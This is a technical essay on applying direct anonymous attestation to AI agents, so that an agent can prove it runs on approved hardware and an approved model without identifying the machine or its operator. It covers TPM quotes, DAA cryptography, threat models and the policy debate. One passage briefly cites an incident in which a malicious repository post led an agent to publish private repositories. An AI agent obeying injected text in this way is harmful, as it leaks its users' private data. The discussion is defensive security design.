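# Direct Anonymous Attestation for AI Agents: Proving Approved Hardware and an Approved Model Without Identifying the Machine or Its Operator

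## Remote attestation and why it identifies the machine

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) is a digital signature scheme that lets a security chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published it in 2004. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that writes the standard for these chips, adopted it in version 1.2.

DAA may have a new use with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions on someone's behalf. An online service may require assurance that an agent runs on hardware the service trusts and uses a model on its approved list. The deployer, the person or organisation that runs the agent, may be willing to prove both but not to reveal who they are or which machine they use. DAA seems well suited to this, but no known production system uses it this way for agents, so a designer has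 to assemble one from parts built for other purposes.

In remote attestation, a machine's hardware signs a statement about what the machine is and what software it has loaded, and a remote party, called the verifier, checks the statement. As defined in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025), the check should establish that the device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised changes. The relying party then uses the result to grant or refuse access, and often one organisation plays both roles. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the examples of a bank that refuses to transact with any system not known to be in a good state and a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to devices that pass the check.

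### From power-on to a checked quote

Suppose a deployer runs an agent on a single server that contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip or firmware equivalent that holds keys and signs measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or data, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes.

The TPM generates its endorsement key from a secret seed stored in the chip. This key is permanent and identifies one particular TPM, and the chance of two chips sharing one is negligible. The manufacturer issues a certificate for it. The chip can also generate attestation keys, which it uses to sign its reports. Every report that the chip composes from its own internal state begins with a fixed marker value, and the chip will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the same value. Without this restriction, the server's owner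 could write a false report and have the chip sign it.

When the server powers on, the processor first runs code stored in read-only memory. That code hashes the bootloader and sends the hash to the TPM before running the bootloader, which then does the same for the operating system kernel. Birkholz and colleagues describe this process, known as measured boot, as a cascade in which each layer measures the next before starting it. The kernel can extend the cascade by measuring an application, which on this server would be the agent's software. The TPM only records what other components send it, so the measurements are only as trustworthy as the code that runs first. Nothing on the machine can measure that code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer.

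The TPM keeps the measurements in a few registers that software cannot directly overwrite. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, the chip extends a register with each new measurement by joining the old value to the new hash and hashing the pair.

new register value = H(old register value ‖ measurement)

Suppose an attacker has replaced the bootloader. The machine records the replacement's hash in the register before running it. The replacement can add further measurements, but it cannot return the register to the value a clean boot would have produced without breaking the hash function. Measured boot therefore makes it hard to hide that bad software has run, but does not prevent it from running.

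When the agent contacts a service, the service's verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge. The TPM signs the register values together with the challenge to produce a quote. The server returns the quote with a log of the individual measurements and the certificates for the TPM's keys. The verifier checks that the certificates lead to a manufacturer it trusts, that the signature is valid and that the quote contains the challenge it just sent, which rules out a replay of an older quote. It then recomputes the register values from the log and compares the log's entries with reference hashes from the software vendors. If all the checks pass, the service lets the agent in.

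The challenge shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. The Trusted Computing Group points out that evidence goes stale as soon as the software it describes changes. If someone updates the agent's software after boot and nothing measures it again, the server will keep producing valid quotes about software it no longer runs.

Many deployers rent their servers. The customer gets a virtual machine, and the cloud provider can supply it with a virtual TPM, which is software that Intel says typically runs in the hypervisor, the layer that runs the virtual machines. A quote from such a TPM is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the hypervisor. A confidential virtual machine reduces that dependence because the processor encrypts its memory and isolates it from the host, measures what is loaded into it at launch, and signs a report with the processor's own key. The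 steps are otherwise much the same as above, and current cloud quotes contain identifiers of their own.

### How a quote leads to one chip

Anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and use it to sign the expected measurements, so a verifier needs evidence that the signing key is held in a genuine TPM before trusting a quote. Ordinarily, this evidence is a chain from the attestation key to the endorsement key and then to the manufacturer, and that chain also identifies the individual chip.

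The usual users of attestation want it to identify the machine. A company that checks its own laptops, for example, wants to know which one failed. tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods* (2019) describes a setup in which the owner collects each device's endorsement key, attestation key and certificates before the first attestation, and the verifier stores them in a local database with the expected software state.

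When an agent visits other people's services, however, the key works as a tracking identifier, and a worse one than a browser cookie because the deployer can't clear it. Two services that compare their records can see that the same machine contacted both, even if neither can name it. Anyone with access to a sales record or a cloud provider's inventory can then trace the chip to the customer. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, which is that the general architecture assumes a verifier can single out every attesting device, even though some applications can't allow this.

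A TPM can generate as many attestation keys as its owner likes, including a fresh one for each service. Each new key must still be certified, and if the endorsement key is used to do this, every new key can be traced to the same chip.

### Two simple remedies

The crudest fix is to put the same secret key in every TPM, so that a signature reveals nothing about which chip produced it. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, gives the reason this would never work in practice. Once somebody extracts the key from one chip and publishes it, verifiers can no longer tell real TPMs from fake ones, and they can't revoke the key without also revoking every honest machine. Owners can attack their own chips at leisure, and they have a strong incentive to do so because one success compromises every TPM.

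The TCG's first solution relied on a third party, a privacy certification authority (privacy CA) that knows the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. Before the agent server connects to a new service, its TPM generates a fresh attestation key, sends the public half to the authority, and proves that the key belongs to one of these TPMs. In TPM 2.0, the authority can check this by encrypting a random value so that only a chip with the endorsement key can recover it, and tying the value to the new attestation key. The chip releases the value only if it holds both keys. After a successful check, the authority certifies the attestation key. The service sees that certificate and learns nothing about the endorsement key.

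This handles theft reasonably well. If someone publishes the private half of an endorsement key, the authority removes that key from its list. If the authority receives an implausible number of certificate requests for one endorsement key, it can start refusing them at a threshold it chooses.

However, a server must contact the authority for every new attestation key, so the authority must be online and highly available while staying as secure as a certification authority that normally works offline. A server could contact it less often by showing one attestation key to many services, but those services could then link its visits. Camenisch also notes that the authority knows which chip each certificate belongs to, so a verifier can identify the TPM if the authority colludes with it or the authority's records leak. In an earlier paper, *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, Camenisch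 called the trust involved the more severe problem. He wrote that verifiers have to believe that the authority certifies only genuine chips, and that it was unclear who would offer such a service.

The complaint about availability is probably the most outdated, since issuing certificates automatically over the internet is now routine, but the complaint about records still applies in full. A privacy CA for AI agents would accumulate a table of which machine used which key and when, and an intruder or a court that obtained the table could use it to identify the machines. What the Trusted Computing Group calls the passport model has the same weakness. In that model, a verifier checks the quote once and gives the machine a signed result to show to other services. Those services see only the result, but the verifier learns which machine it checked.

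### Group signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

A better scheme would give each chip its own secret, so that stealing one wouldn't compromise the others, while still letting verifiers check all signatures against one public key. Group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991, come close to this, as Boneh, Boyen and Shacham note in *Short Group Signatures* (2004). A manager enrols members, and each member gets a private signing key. Anyone can use the group public key to check that some member signed a message, but they can't tell which one. The manager usually keeps a special key that can "open" a signature to identify the signer.

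Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible by letting you convince someone that you know a secret without revealing anything else about it. Camenisch starts with the simplest case, a protocol by Schnorr. The prover holds a secret number and has published a value computed from it, using a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. The prover then picks a second number at random and sends the verifier a value computed from it in the same way. The verifier replies with a random challenge. The prover multiplies the secret by the challenge, subtracts the product from the second number and sends back the result, which the verifier can check against the two public values.

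Correct answers to two different challenges for the same opening value would be enough to solve for the secret, so a prover who can answer both must in effect know it. A prover who doesn't know the secret can cheat only by guessing the challenge in advance and preparing an opening value to suit it. The verifier can make a successful guess as unlikely as it needs to be. Camenisch suggests eight rounds of ten-bit challenges, which leaves a cheat one chance in 2^80. The random number masks the secret in every answer, as long as the prover never uses the same number twice.

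The prover can turn this exchange into a signature by computing the challenge itself, as a hash of its opening value and the message it wants to sign. Because the prover can't control the hash's output, the hash can replace the verifier's challenge, and anyone can check the signature later.

Schnorr's protocol alone would still identify the prover, because the published value belongs to only one prover. A group signature can instead prove that the signer knows some secret number and the group manager's certificate on that number, without revealing either.

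### What DAA added in 2004

Brickell, Camenisch and Chen adapted this machinery to the TPM. A device first enrols with an issuer, which learns the chip's identity because the chip authenticates with its endorsement key. The chip chooses a secret, and the issuer signs it without seeing it, which gives the device a credential. The device can then prove to any verifier that it holds such a credential, and it re-randomises the credential each time. The verifier needs only the issuer's group public key. The issuer can stay out of later transactions, and according to Birkholz and colleagues it gains nothing by colluding with the verifier, since it cannot recognise its own credential once it has been randomised. This resolves the two main complaints about privacy CAs, although verifiers still have to trust the issuer to enrol only genuine chips.

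The designers left out the power to open signatures. Anyone who held it could name every signer, as the privacy CA could. Without it, if an agent abuses a service, nobody can recover the machine's identity from the signature, whatever their reason. Some will consider this a strength, but a service that expects to pursue abusers should know about it before adopting the scheme.

Without an opener, DAA needs another way to deal with stolen keys. Each signature includes a pseudonym, which the chip computes from its secret and a number called the base, and a proof that the chip computed it correctly. If someone extracts a chip's secret and publishes it, any verifier can compute the pseudonym that secret would give and reject signatures that match. Nobody has to certify the list of stolen secrets because, as Camenisch points out, anyone can check that a credential is real once all of it is public.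 But if a thief keeps the secret private and it never reaches a list, the stolen key can still produce signatures that verifiers accept.

The pseudonym also makes linking optional. If the chip picks a new random base each time, its pseudonyms look unrelated. If it derives the base from a fixed string, called the basename, it produces the same pseudonym whenever that basename is used. A verifier that requires its own name as the basename can count how often each chip turns up, and might notice that a thousand supposed agents share one stolen key. Chen, in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, presents linkability as the user's choice. The mathematics allows that choice, but a verifier can turn away anyone who won't use its basename, so in practice the choice is more like a negotiation. The two sides can compromise on a basename that changes every day, for example.

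Camenisch acknowledged that DAA with a fixed basename gives honest users less privacy than the old privacy CA did, because a privacy CA could issue a new certificate for every transaction. He proposed separating the service from the counting of how often a device appears. The device first proves itself under a fixed basename to the party that counts and, if it has not appeared too often, receives an anonymous one-time certificate. Later it shows that certificate to the service, with a DAA proof under a random base. This requires no modification to the TPM. The party that counts can't link the device's visit to the service with the earlier proof, even if it is also the service, but the device has to leave some time between the two steps or the timing alone will link them.

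All of this protects only the signature, so the signed content can still identify the machine. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require that the evidence not be unique to one device and that the group be large enough to hide in. An agent server with a custom kernel reports a measurement that no other machine reports. Its anonymity set, meaning the machines that could have produced the attestation given everything the verifier sees, then has one member, however many chips the issuer has enrolled. Their unfinished draft, which tries to fit DAA into the Internet Engineering Task Force's general attestation architecture, reached its working group's last call for comments, then expired on 3 September 2026.

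### The chip, its host and who has to be honest

A TPM has little computing power, so DAA is designed to give it as little computation as possible. The TPM keeps the secret and performs the steps that use it. The host, meaning the rest of the machine and its software, stores the remainder of the credential and does most of the computation needed to disguise it.

Camenisch explains why the work is split between the TPM and its host. A corrupt host must never be able to authenticate without the TPM, so everything that proves genuineness stays inside the TPM. The TPM cannot guarantee anonymity by itself, because all its communication passes through the host, and a corrupt host could add a serial number to every message. Since privacy depends on the host anyway, the host may as well do the privacy work. Anonymity returns once the owner removes the corrupt software.

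Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008) found in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that the scheme puts an unnecessarily large burden on the host, which corrupt administrators can exploit to violate privacy. So good intentions are probably not enough, and the host also has to carry out its share of the protocol correctly.

This is not very alarming for a deployer with its own server, since the party that wants to stay hidden controls the host. On a rented server, part of the host may belong to the cloud provider, which already knows its customer's name and could tag the messages. Moving the disguising steps into a confidential virtual machine would keep them out of the provider's reach, but the messages would still leave through the provider's network.

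## Specifying what the agent must prove and what must stay hidden

A verifier can't check the statement "this is an approved agent" until someone breaks it into parts. For an agent on a remote server, four clauses cover most of what a service is likely to mean:

1. The machine contains genuine hardware of a type that the verifier accepts.
2. That hardware runs an acceptable version of its firmware.
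3. The model in use belongs to the approved-model set, the published list of model measurements that the verifier accepts.
4. The service's connection ends, right now, in that very machine.

A laptop running a software imitation of a TPM fails the first clause. A genuine processor with outdated firmware passes the first but fails the second, which matters because a known firmware flaw may let an attacker extract the key that signs the quote.

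The third clause is the main reason to attest an agent instead of just giving it a password or certificate. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued credential while running a compromised model, and that verified hardware alone isn't enough either. Someone also has to decide what counts as the model, because a service that checks only the weights will accept approved weights with a hostile system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions). *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, compares the model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved values just before the model runs.

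That design is a simulation in which the checks run inside one process, and nobody signs the result because no untrusted party produces the measurement. A remote service needs the hardware to sign, because the deployer controls the machine and may lie. The simulation also doesn't recheck agents that receive the request later. The four clauses have the same limit, because they describe only the machine on the connection and not any other agent it passes work to.

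The fourth clause, which is easy to forget, guards against relaying. Suppose a deployer runs an unapproved model on a cheap server and keeps one approved machine elsewhere. The cheap server forwards the service's challenge to the approved machine and returns the signed answer. The signature is genuine and the challenge is fresh, but the service is talking to the wrong model. To prevent this, the measured software usually generates the connection's key pair itself and includes the public key in the signed message. It must then keep the private key to itself and refuse to act as a relay.

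*RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes a related "diversion" attack, in which someone who controls the network and holds the attestation key of any machine in the world redirects a connection to a compromised machine. In ordinary attestation, a verifier that knows which machine to expect can reject another machine's key. DAA deliberately gives up this defence. Every enrolled chip's signature is equally acceptable to the verifier, so one stolen key could work for any connection. The IETF has formed a working group to standardise the binding between attestation and connection. According to the FOSDEM conference talk *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, the options are to attest before, during or after the handshake that sets up the encrypted channel.

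All four clauses have to describe the same machine, so a single signature should cover them all. When quotes identify the chip, a verifier can see that the hardware proof and the model measurement came from the same machine. Anonymous proofs have no such identifier, so without a single signature, a dishonest operator could combine the hardware proof from one machine with the model measurement from another.

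### What the evidence gives away

The deployer may want to hide any of four things:

- The device, which keys, serial numbers and certificates can identify.
- The deployer's own identity, which a network address, a payment or a login can reveal.
- The cloud account, which the provider can match to a customer from an instance identifier.
- The exact model or version, which may be a trade secret or tell an attacker which weaknesses to try.

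A DAA signature hides only the device. The rest depends on what else the agent sends.

Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026) argue in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* that the IETF's attestation architecture mentions only in passing that a verifier might be malicious. They are concerned with coercive uses, in which a verifier or relying party demands attestation to extract information that the machine would not otherwise disclose. Their draft is an individual submission from June 2026, due to expire on 20 December.

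The draft sorts claims into five classes. Identity-related information concerns a person or organisation. Attester Identifiers, such as a serial number or a public key, refer to one machine. Fingerprints identify a machine through a combination of details that need not be unique individually. According to the draft, hashes of customised software quickly become fingerprints. Vendor Info reveals a device's make and model. Everything else is unclassified, and the machine may release it freely.

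Ounsworth and colleagues wrote this scheme for devices, and a language model has no obvious place in it. If a company has fine-tuned a model for its own use, the model's hash singles out that company, because nobody else reports it. The hash of a popular model looks more like Vendor Info, which includes software versions. The draft recommends withholding Vendor Info on the open internet unless the owner has agreed to join a service that needs it.

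How much information leaks also depends on how the evidence reaches the verifier. In the passport model, the service sees only the verifier's signed result. In the background-check model, the machine gives the evidence to the service, which forwards it to a verifier and can read and keep it. The draft therefore requires the machine to encrypt sensitive evidence so that only the verifier can read it. Encryption doesn't hide the details if the verifier's answer repeats them, so Ounsworth and colleagues recommend a short result, such as "baseline satisfied", that is valid at only one service. They also warn that if an authority issues an ordinary certificate based on the evidence, the certificate will link every later use to the machine.

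Neither route hides the measurements from the verifier, which needs them for its checks. Ounsworth and colleagues accept that system designers can limit and audit this exposure but can't generally remove it. DAA removes one part of it, the chip's identity. The IETF architecture was slow to accommodate this. *SoK*, by Sardar, Fossati and Frost, lists as one of the architecture's limitations that it cannot express anonymous attestation such as Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel's relative of DAA.

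To protect against coercion, the draft requires each machine to keep a list of the verifiers it trusts, and recommends limiting which claims each verifier may see. This should work against an unfamiliar verifier, but it will probably do less against a service the deployer can't do without, because the deployer will add that service's verifier to the list.

A service often needs only a yes or no, and the draft suggests zero-knowledge proofs for these cases. A machine could prove that its firmware is at least a given version, or that a measured component belongs to an approved set, without revealing which version or which member. Such a proof could satisfy the third clause while hiding the exact model.

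The attributes an agent reveals can narrow down which machine it runs on, even if the signature leaks nothing. Suppose an issuer has enrolled 10,000 machines. An agent that reveals a processor type shared by a quarter of them has an anonymity set of 2,500. If it also reveals a firmware version shared by a tenth of those, the set shrinks to 250. Revealing a model version that one in fifty of those runs leaves only five machines.

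*One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues) describes DAA credentials with certified attributes, which let a device disclose some attributes and keep the others hidden. This works well for the processor type but poorly for the model, because the issuer certifies the attributes at enrolment and the deployer can load a different model later.

### What the signature has to guarantee

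Camenisch and colleagues also define unforgeability for the signature itself. If the issuer is honest, an attacker with *n* corrupt, unrevoked chips can produce at most *n* signatures under one basename that don't link to each other. For example, a thief who has extracted three keys can show a service three pseudonyms under that basename, but a fourth would violate the definition. So would any signature that a corrupt host produced without its honest chip. This guarantee is weaker than the name suggests, because a thief can sign with a stolen key without violating the definition, and a service can't count pseudonyms at all if every signature uses a fresh basename.

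Anonymity means that nobody can tell which enrolled device produced a signature. Even if a service and the issuer pool their records, they must be unable to match a visit to an enrolment. Anonymity fails if the host doesn't re-randomise its credential, because the issuer will recognise the credential it issued.

Unlinkability is a stronger requirement than anonymity. In the test that Camenisch and colleagues use, an attacker receives two signatures with different basenames and must decide whether one honest device made both. If an agent visits a shop on Monday and Tuesday under different basenames, the scheme passes if the shop can only guess whether it was the same machine. A permanent pseudonym would fail this test even if nobody could trace it to a chip. The agent would be anonymous in the narrow sense, but a long record of its visits might well reveal the deployer.

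User-controlled linkability means that a device's signatures can be linked if and only if they use the same basename. For example, a shop that changes its basename daily can count an agent's visits on Monday but can't connect them to Tuesday's. The property fails if a device can show two pseudonyms under one basename, since the shop would then count one machine as two. Even if the cryptography works, two services that insist on the same basename can compare pseudonyms, so the host should refuse any basename that doesn't include the name of the service it is contacting.

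Forward anonymity protects old signatures if the host later becomes corrupt. Suppose an intruder takes over an agent's server in June and wants to know which visits the agent made in March. If the March signatures had no basename, the intruder can't recognise them, provided the chip's commands offer no way to test old signatures. If they used a fixed basename, the intruder can have the chip sign under it again and compare the pseudonyms. Camenisch and colleagues conclude that only signatures without a basename can have forward anonymity, and that their own schemes achieve it only without signature-based revocation, which bans a device based on a signature it made earlier. A designer therefore has to choose between banning abusive agents this way and protecting the history of a server that someone later seizes. Forward anonymity doesn't cover theft of the chip's secret, because anyone who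 has the secret can test it against stored pseudonyms.

Non-frameability means that nobody else can produce a signature that links to an honest machine's signatures. This must hold even against a corrupt issuer, which can make up any number of devices but never learns an honest machine's secret. But if a chip leaks its secret, someone else can send abusive requests under the machine's pseudonym, and the service will ban an innocent deployer.

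### Who might attack

Different parties can break different properties, and some do much more damage together than alone.

| Attacker | Method | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Relays the challenge to an approved machine | The live-connection clause |
| Deployer with an extracted key | Signs false measurements | The hardware, firmware and model clauses |
| Verifier | Insists on a long-lived basename or detailed evidence | Unlinkability; secrecy of the model version |
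| Several verifiers | Insist on a shared basename and compare pseudonyms | Unlinkability; the user's control over linking |
| Issuer | Enrols fake devices | Unforgeability |
| Issuer and verifier | Put devices in tiny groups, or match enrolment times to visits | Anonymity |
| Cloud host | Tags outgoing messages, or misuses a virtual TPM it controls | Anonymity and unlinkability; all four clauses |
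| Cloud host and verifier | Compare network logs | Secrecy of the deployer and the cloud account |
| Tampered chip | Signs false measurements | The hardware, firmware and model clauses |
| Tampered chip and anyone who can read its hidden signals | Conceals an identifier or its secret key in signatures | Anonymity, unlinkability and non-frameability |
| Later intruder on the host | Has the chip sign again under old basenames | Forward anonymity |

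Older DAA schemes protect privacy only if both the host and the chip are honest. The scheme by Camenisch and colleagues still needs an honest host but not an honest chip, because it gives the host its own share of the signing secret and closes the channel through which a chip could send hidden signals.

On a rented server, that makes the cloud provider the hardest attacker to exclude. Confidential virtual machines are supposed to remove the need to trust the provider, but *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) finds that customers usually still trust it for closed-source boot software, for early boot measurements in the virtual TPM and even for attestation itself. Sardar checked whether the big providers' offerings have open-source, independently reproducible virtual machine firmware, run the virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, and let the customer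 fetch the raw evidence directly. Amazon met the first and third conditions, Microsoft only the second and Google only the third.

The cloud host and the verifier can together link an agent to its deployer without a cryptographic attack. The host knows which customer opened a connection at 14:03, and the verifier knows what the agent did at 14:03, so they can match their records by time. A deployer worried about this needs protection at the network level, whatever signature scheme the agent uses.

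### Whether a service should ask at all

Hiding the machine's identity doesn't help a deployer whose machine isn't on the approved list. The Internet Architecture Board (2023), which oversees the technical direction of internet standards, raised this concern about exclusion. It accepted that attestation helps to prevent fraud and abuse, but warned against making it a barrier to otherwise open services. Unlike authentication, which works with any software that follows the protocol, attestation restricts which software may take part. The board expected this to lock users into a few products and obstruct security research. A proposal called Web Environment Integrity had recently highlighted the risk.

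The statement makes an exception for services that intentionally restrict access, and calls attestation valuable there. For open services, it recommends signals that impose no strict hardware or software requirements and a clear fallback for clients that can't attest.

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group that supports attested hardware, asked the board to amend the statement. It argued that harm comes from particular policies and that the board had condemned the mechanism too. It listed beneficial uses, such as detecting unpatched software, and named DAA among the privacy-preserving work it valued. The IAB responded in February with its *Reply to the Confidential Computing Consortium's Liaison Statement* (2024), and the original statement remains in force.

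The consortium is right that one mechanism can serve good and bad policies. But DAA makes the policy that worried the board easier to adopt, because it removes the privacy objection while still allowing exclusion. An approved-model set could shut out a new open model or a researcher's modified one.

There is still a case for checking agents. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) notes that agents read untrusted text, start other programs and act without a human checking each step, usually with credentials that work from any machine. In one 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools installed there to help search for secrets. Keys locked in hardware would have been much harder to steal. In another 2025 incident, a malicious post in a public code repository led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories.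 All four clauses could have been true of that agent, but its permissions were too broad.

The board's distinction seems a good guide for agents too. A hospital database or a payment system can reasonably demand the full claim. A public website whose problem is the volume of requests can use an anonymous rate limit instead, which doesn't require the agent to prove anything about its hardware or model. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) argues for limiting the rate of agents' requests without tracking them, and Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring deployment of one such scheme.

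### What the agent proposals offer

Most proposals for agent identity are meant to make agents easier to recognise. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, describes CrossGuard, which ties each agent's identity to its protected execution environment through attestation records on a blockchain. CrossGuard works across Intel and AMD hardware, which would be useful here. But a shared record of which agent runs in which environment is nearly the opposite of what an anonymous deployer wants.

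The Agent Authenticator aims to give agents an equivalent of passkeys, the hardware-held login keys that people use in place of passwords. A separate program holds the keys and signs only what a human has authorised in a signed "mandate". It translates each vendor's attestation into an assurance level, which a verifier appraises:

- AL0: the keys are in ordinary software.
- AL1: the keys are in a platform keystore without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity.
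- AL2: the keys are in dedicated hardware such as a TPM, but the host's software isn't isolated.
- AL3: the keys are in a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures its runtime.

A service can then write a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without understanding every vendor's format. The levels also hide the processor's make and firmware version, much as Ounsworth and colleagues recommend. But they grade how well the machine protects its keys, and no level requires a particular model, so the third clause would need separate evidence.

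Ganesan considers four adversaries: someone who plants instructions in text the agent reads, malicious code on the same computer, a network attacker, and someone who controls the software image in the cloud. The deployer isn't among them, and Ganesan explicitly excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine. That makes sense for a design meant to protect deployers from hijacked agents, but a service that suspects the deployer of swapping the model has to defend against an attacker with those rights.

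The paper presents a design and an informal analysis, without a full implementation. Ganesan acknowledges that hardware attestation is linkable across services and that sending only the levels is a partial remedy, and leaves DAA or anonymous credentials to future work. Adding DAA would hide the chip's identity but not the deployer's, because the design has a named human approve every credential and links the credential to that person's account at the service.

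*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, posted on an Ethereum research forum in May 2026, prioritizes privacy. It builds on ERC-8004, a draft standard that registers agents on the Ethereum blockchain and publishes feedback about them, so anyone can see who uses which agent. Under ACTA, an issuer signs a credential that lists an agent's attributes. The agent then proves in zero knowledge that its attributes satisfy a service's policy, which might require an audit score of at least 80, an approved model hash and an operator outside sanctioned jurisdictions. The blockchain records which policy the agent satisfied, an expiry time and a one-time value called a nullifier, but not the attributes.

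ACTA proves nothing about hardware. The post mentions attestation services for trusted execution environments only as possible issuers, alongside audit firms. Even with such an issuer, the credential would show only that the hardware passed an earlier check. The model hash has the same weakness, since it comes from the credential and nobody measures what is running when the agent presents its proof. The post also doesn't require the agent's master secret to be stored in a chip, so a dishonest holder could presumably copy the secret and credential to another machine.

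The agent computes the nullifier from its master secret, the verifier's address and a number that changes each session, much as a chip computes a DAA pseudonym with a fresh basename. The nullifier stops an agent from using one session twice, but it doesn't let a service count how many sessions the same agent opens, which a fixed DAA basename would allow.

Several open questions in the ACTA post also apply to DAA. One is how small the anonymity set can acceptably become, since every extra condition in a policy shrinks it, even when each condition looks harmless alone. Another is the risk that a central issuer could identify agents by logging the credentials it issues. A third is whether a committee of trustees should be able to unmask an agent after proof of abuse. This would restore the power to open signatures, which DAA's designers left out, but divide it among the trustees.

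## Enrolling a device, signing and verifying

Every DAA signature requires a secret that stays inside the chip, so a DAA credential, unlike an ACTA credential, is useless on another machine. *On the Design and Implementation of an Efficient DAA Scheme* (Chen, Page and Smart, 2009) sets out an elliptic-curve version close to the one that TPM 2.0 supports. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for passwordless login, later specified a variant for login devices.

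### The issuer's keys

The scheme works with points on an elliptic curve. Any two points combine to give a third, and cryptographers often write this as multiplication, so g^x means x copies of g combined. A computer can find g^x in a fraction of a second even when x has more than seventy digits. Finding x from g^x is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it.

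DAA uses two groups of such points, with fixed starting points g₁ and g₂. Both have the same prime number of elements, p. It also uses a pairing, a function e that takes one point from each group and returns an element of a third group. Its useful property is what it does to exponents:

e(u^m, v^n) = e(u, v)^(mn)

An exponent can therefore move from one argument to the other, so e(u^m, v) equals e(u, v^m). This lets a verifier check that one point is another point raised to a secret power without learning the power.

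The issuer picks two random secrets, x and y, and publishes the points X = g₂^x and Y = g₂^y as the group public key. It also publishes a Schnorr proof that it knows x and y, and anyone using the key for the first time should check that proof.

The FIDO Alliance requires a separate issuer key for each model of device. Some chips, including TPMs, can't include their own model name in what they sign, so the verifier learns the model from the key that validates the signature. For an agent, a separate key for each chip model would satisfy part of the hardware clause without an extra step, but it would also limit the anonymity set to machines with that chip model.

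### How the chip gets its credential

Enrolment, which the literature calls the join protocol, takes four steps in the version by Chen and colleagues:

1. The issuer makes up a one-time key for authenticating messages, encrypts it with the chip's public endorsement key and sends it with a fresh random number.
2. The chip decrypts the one-time key. It derives its DAA secret f, computes the public value Q = g₁^f and makes a Schnorr proof that it knows f. It then uses the one-time key to compute an authentication tag over Q and the proof.
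3. The issuer checks the tag, the proof and the random number. If they are correct, it picks a random number t and sends back three points: a = g₁^t, b = a^y and c = a^x · Q^(txy).
4. The chip computes a fourth point, d = b^f, and gives it to the host. The host checks the credential with the same two equations that verifiers will use later.

The tag shows the issuer that Q came from the chip with that endorsement key, because no other chip could have decrypted the one-time key. Q also commits the chip to f without revealing it, since the issuer would have to solve a discrete logarithm to compute f from Q.

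The formula for c looks odd because the issuer has to sign a number it can't see. It knows Q, which is g₁^f, so when it raises Q to the power txy it gets g₁^(ftxy), which is the same as a^(xyf). Multiplying by a^x gives

c = a^(x + xyf)

The issuer has now signed f, and only someone who knows x and y could have done so.

Having the chip sign Q with its endorsement key would be simpler, but Chen and colleagues explain that the Trusted Computing Group avoided this for privacy reasons. Anyone who saw such a signature could use it as evidence that a particular chip took part in a transaction. With encryption and a shared one-time key, the chip's tag convinces only the issuer, because the issuer could have computed the same tag itself.

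The chip derives f from a stored seed, a counter and a value that represents the issuer's parameters, so it can have several DAA secrets without storing each of them. An issuer that wants one pseudonym per machine therefore has to check whether it has already enrolled the chip's endorsement key. The FIDO Alliance requires this check for remote enrolment.

Its variant builds the credential in a different order. The issuer sends a random number, and the chip's side hashes it to get the point b. The chip returns d = b^f, and the issuer completes the credential with a = b^(1/y) and c = (a·d)^x. The four points are related exactly as before. A chip that raises arbitrary points to the power of its secret f leaks information about f. The TPM's commands have this flaw, and the new order helps to avoid it.

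On a TPM 2.0, the issuer also checks that the chip generated the DAA key, will never release it to another chip and restricts it to signing. The issuer then encrypts the credential so that the TPM will help to unlock it only if it holds both the endorsement key and that DAA key. A software imitation that copied a real chip's endorsement certificate couldn't open the credential it received. Whitefield, Chen and colleagues found that one compromised TPM could break the standardised join's guarantees for all TPMs, so the join needed a small repair.

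A manufacturer can also run the join protocol on the production line, where physical possession of the chip replaces the endorsement check.

### What the verifier checks

Before each signature, the host disguises the credential by picking a new random number z and raising all four points to the power z. The relations between the points still hold. For example, b^z is still a^z raised to the power y. To anyone who doesn't know z, the new points look unrelated to the old ones.

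The FIDO Alliance requires z to be unguessable and never repeated. If a host's random number generator may be unreliable, the Alliance suggests that the host also hash the service's name and a counter of the host's signatures into z. A repeated z would produce the same four points twice and link the two visits.

From here on, a, b, c and d stand for the randomised points. The verifier receives them with the message and checks two pairing equations.

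e(a, Y) = e(b, g₂)

The left side equals e(a, g₂)^y because Y is g₂^y. The two sides are equal only if b is a^y. If they are equal, whoever made this credential applied the issuer's secret y to a, and the verifier can check this without seeing y.

e(c, g₂) = e(a·d, X)

Moving x out of X in the same way shows that c must be (a·d)^x. If d is b^f, then a·d is a^(1 + yf), and raising that to the power x gives a^(x + xyf). The issuer gave c this form, so the equation shows that the issuer certified the secret f that links b to d.

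These equations don't show that the sender has the secret. Every signature exposes its four points, so an eavesdropper could copy them, raise them to a new random power and send them with a different message. Both equations would still hold. The chip therefore has to prove that it knows f, and it does this with Schnorr's method:

- The chip picks a random number r and computes b^r.
- The host or the chip hashes b^r together with b, d and the message to get a challenge v.
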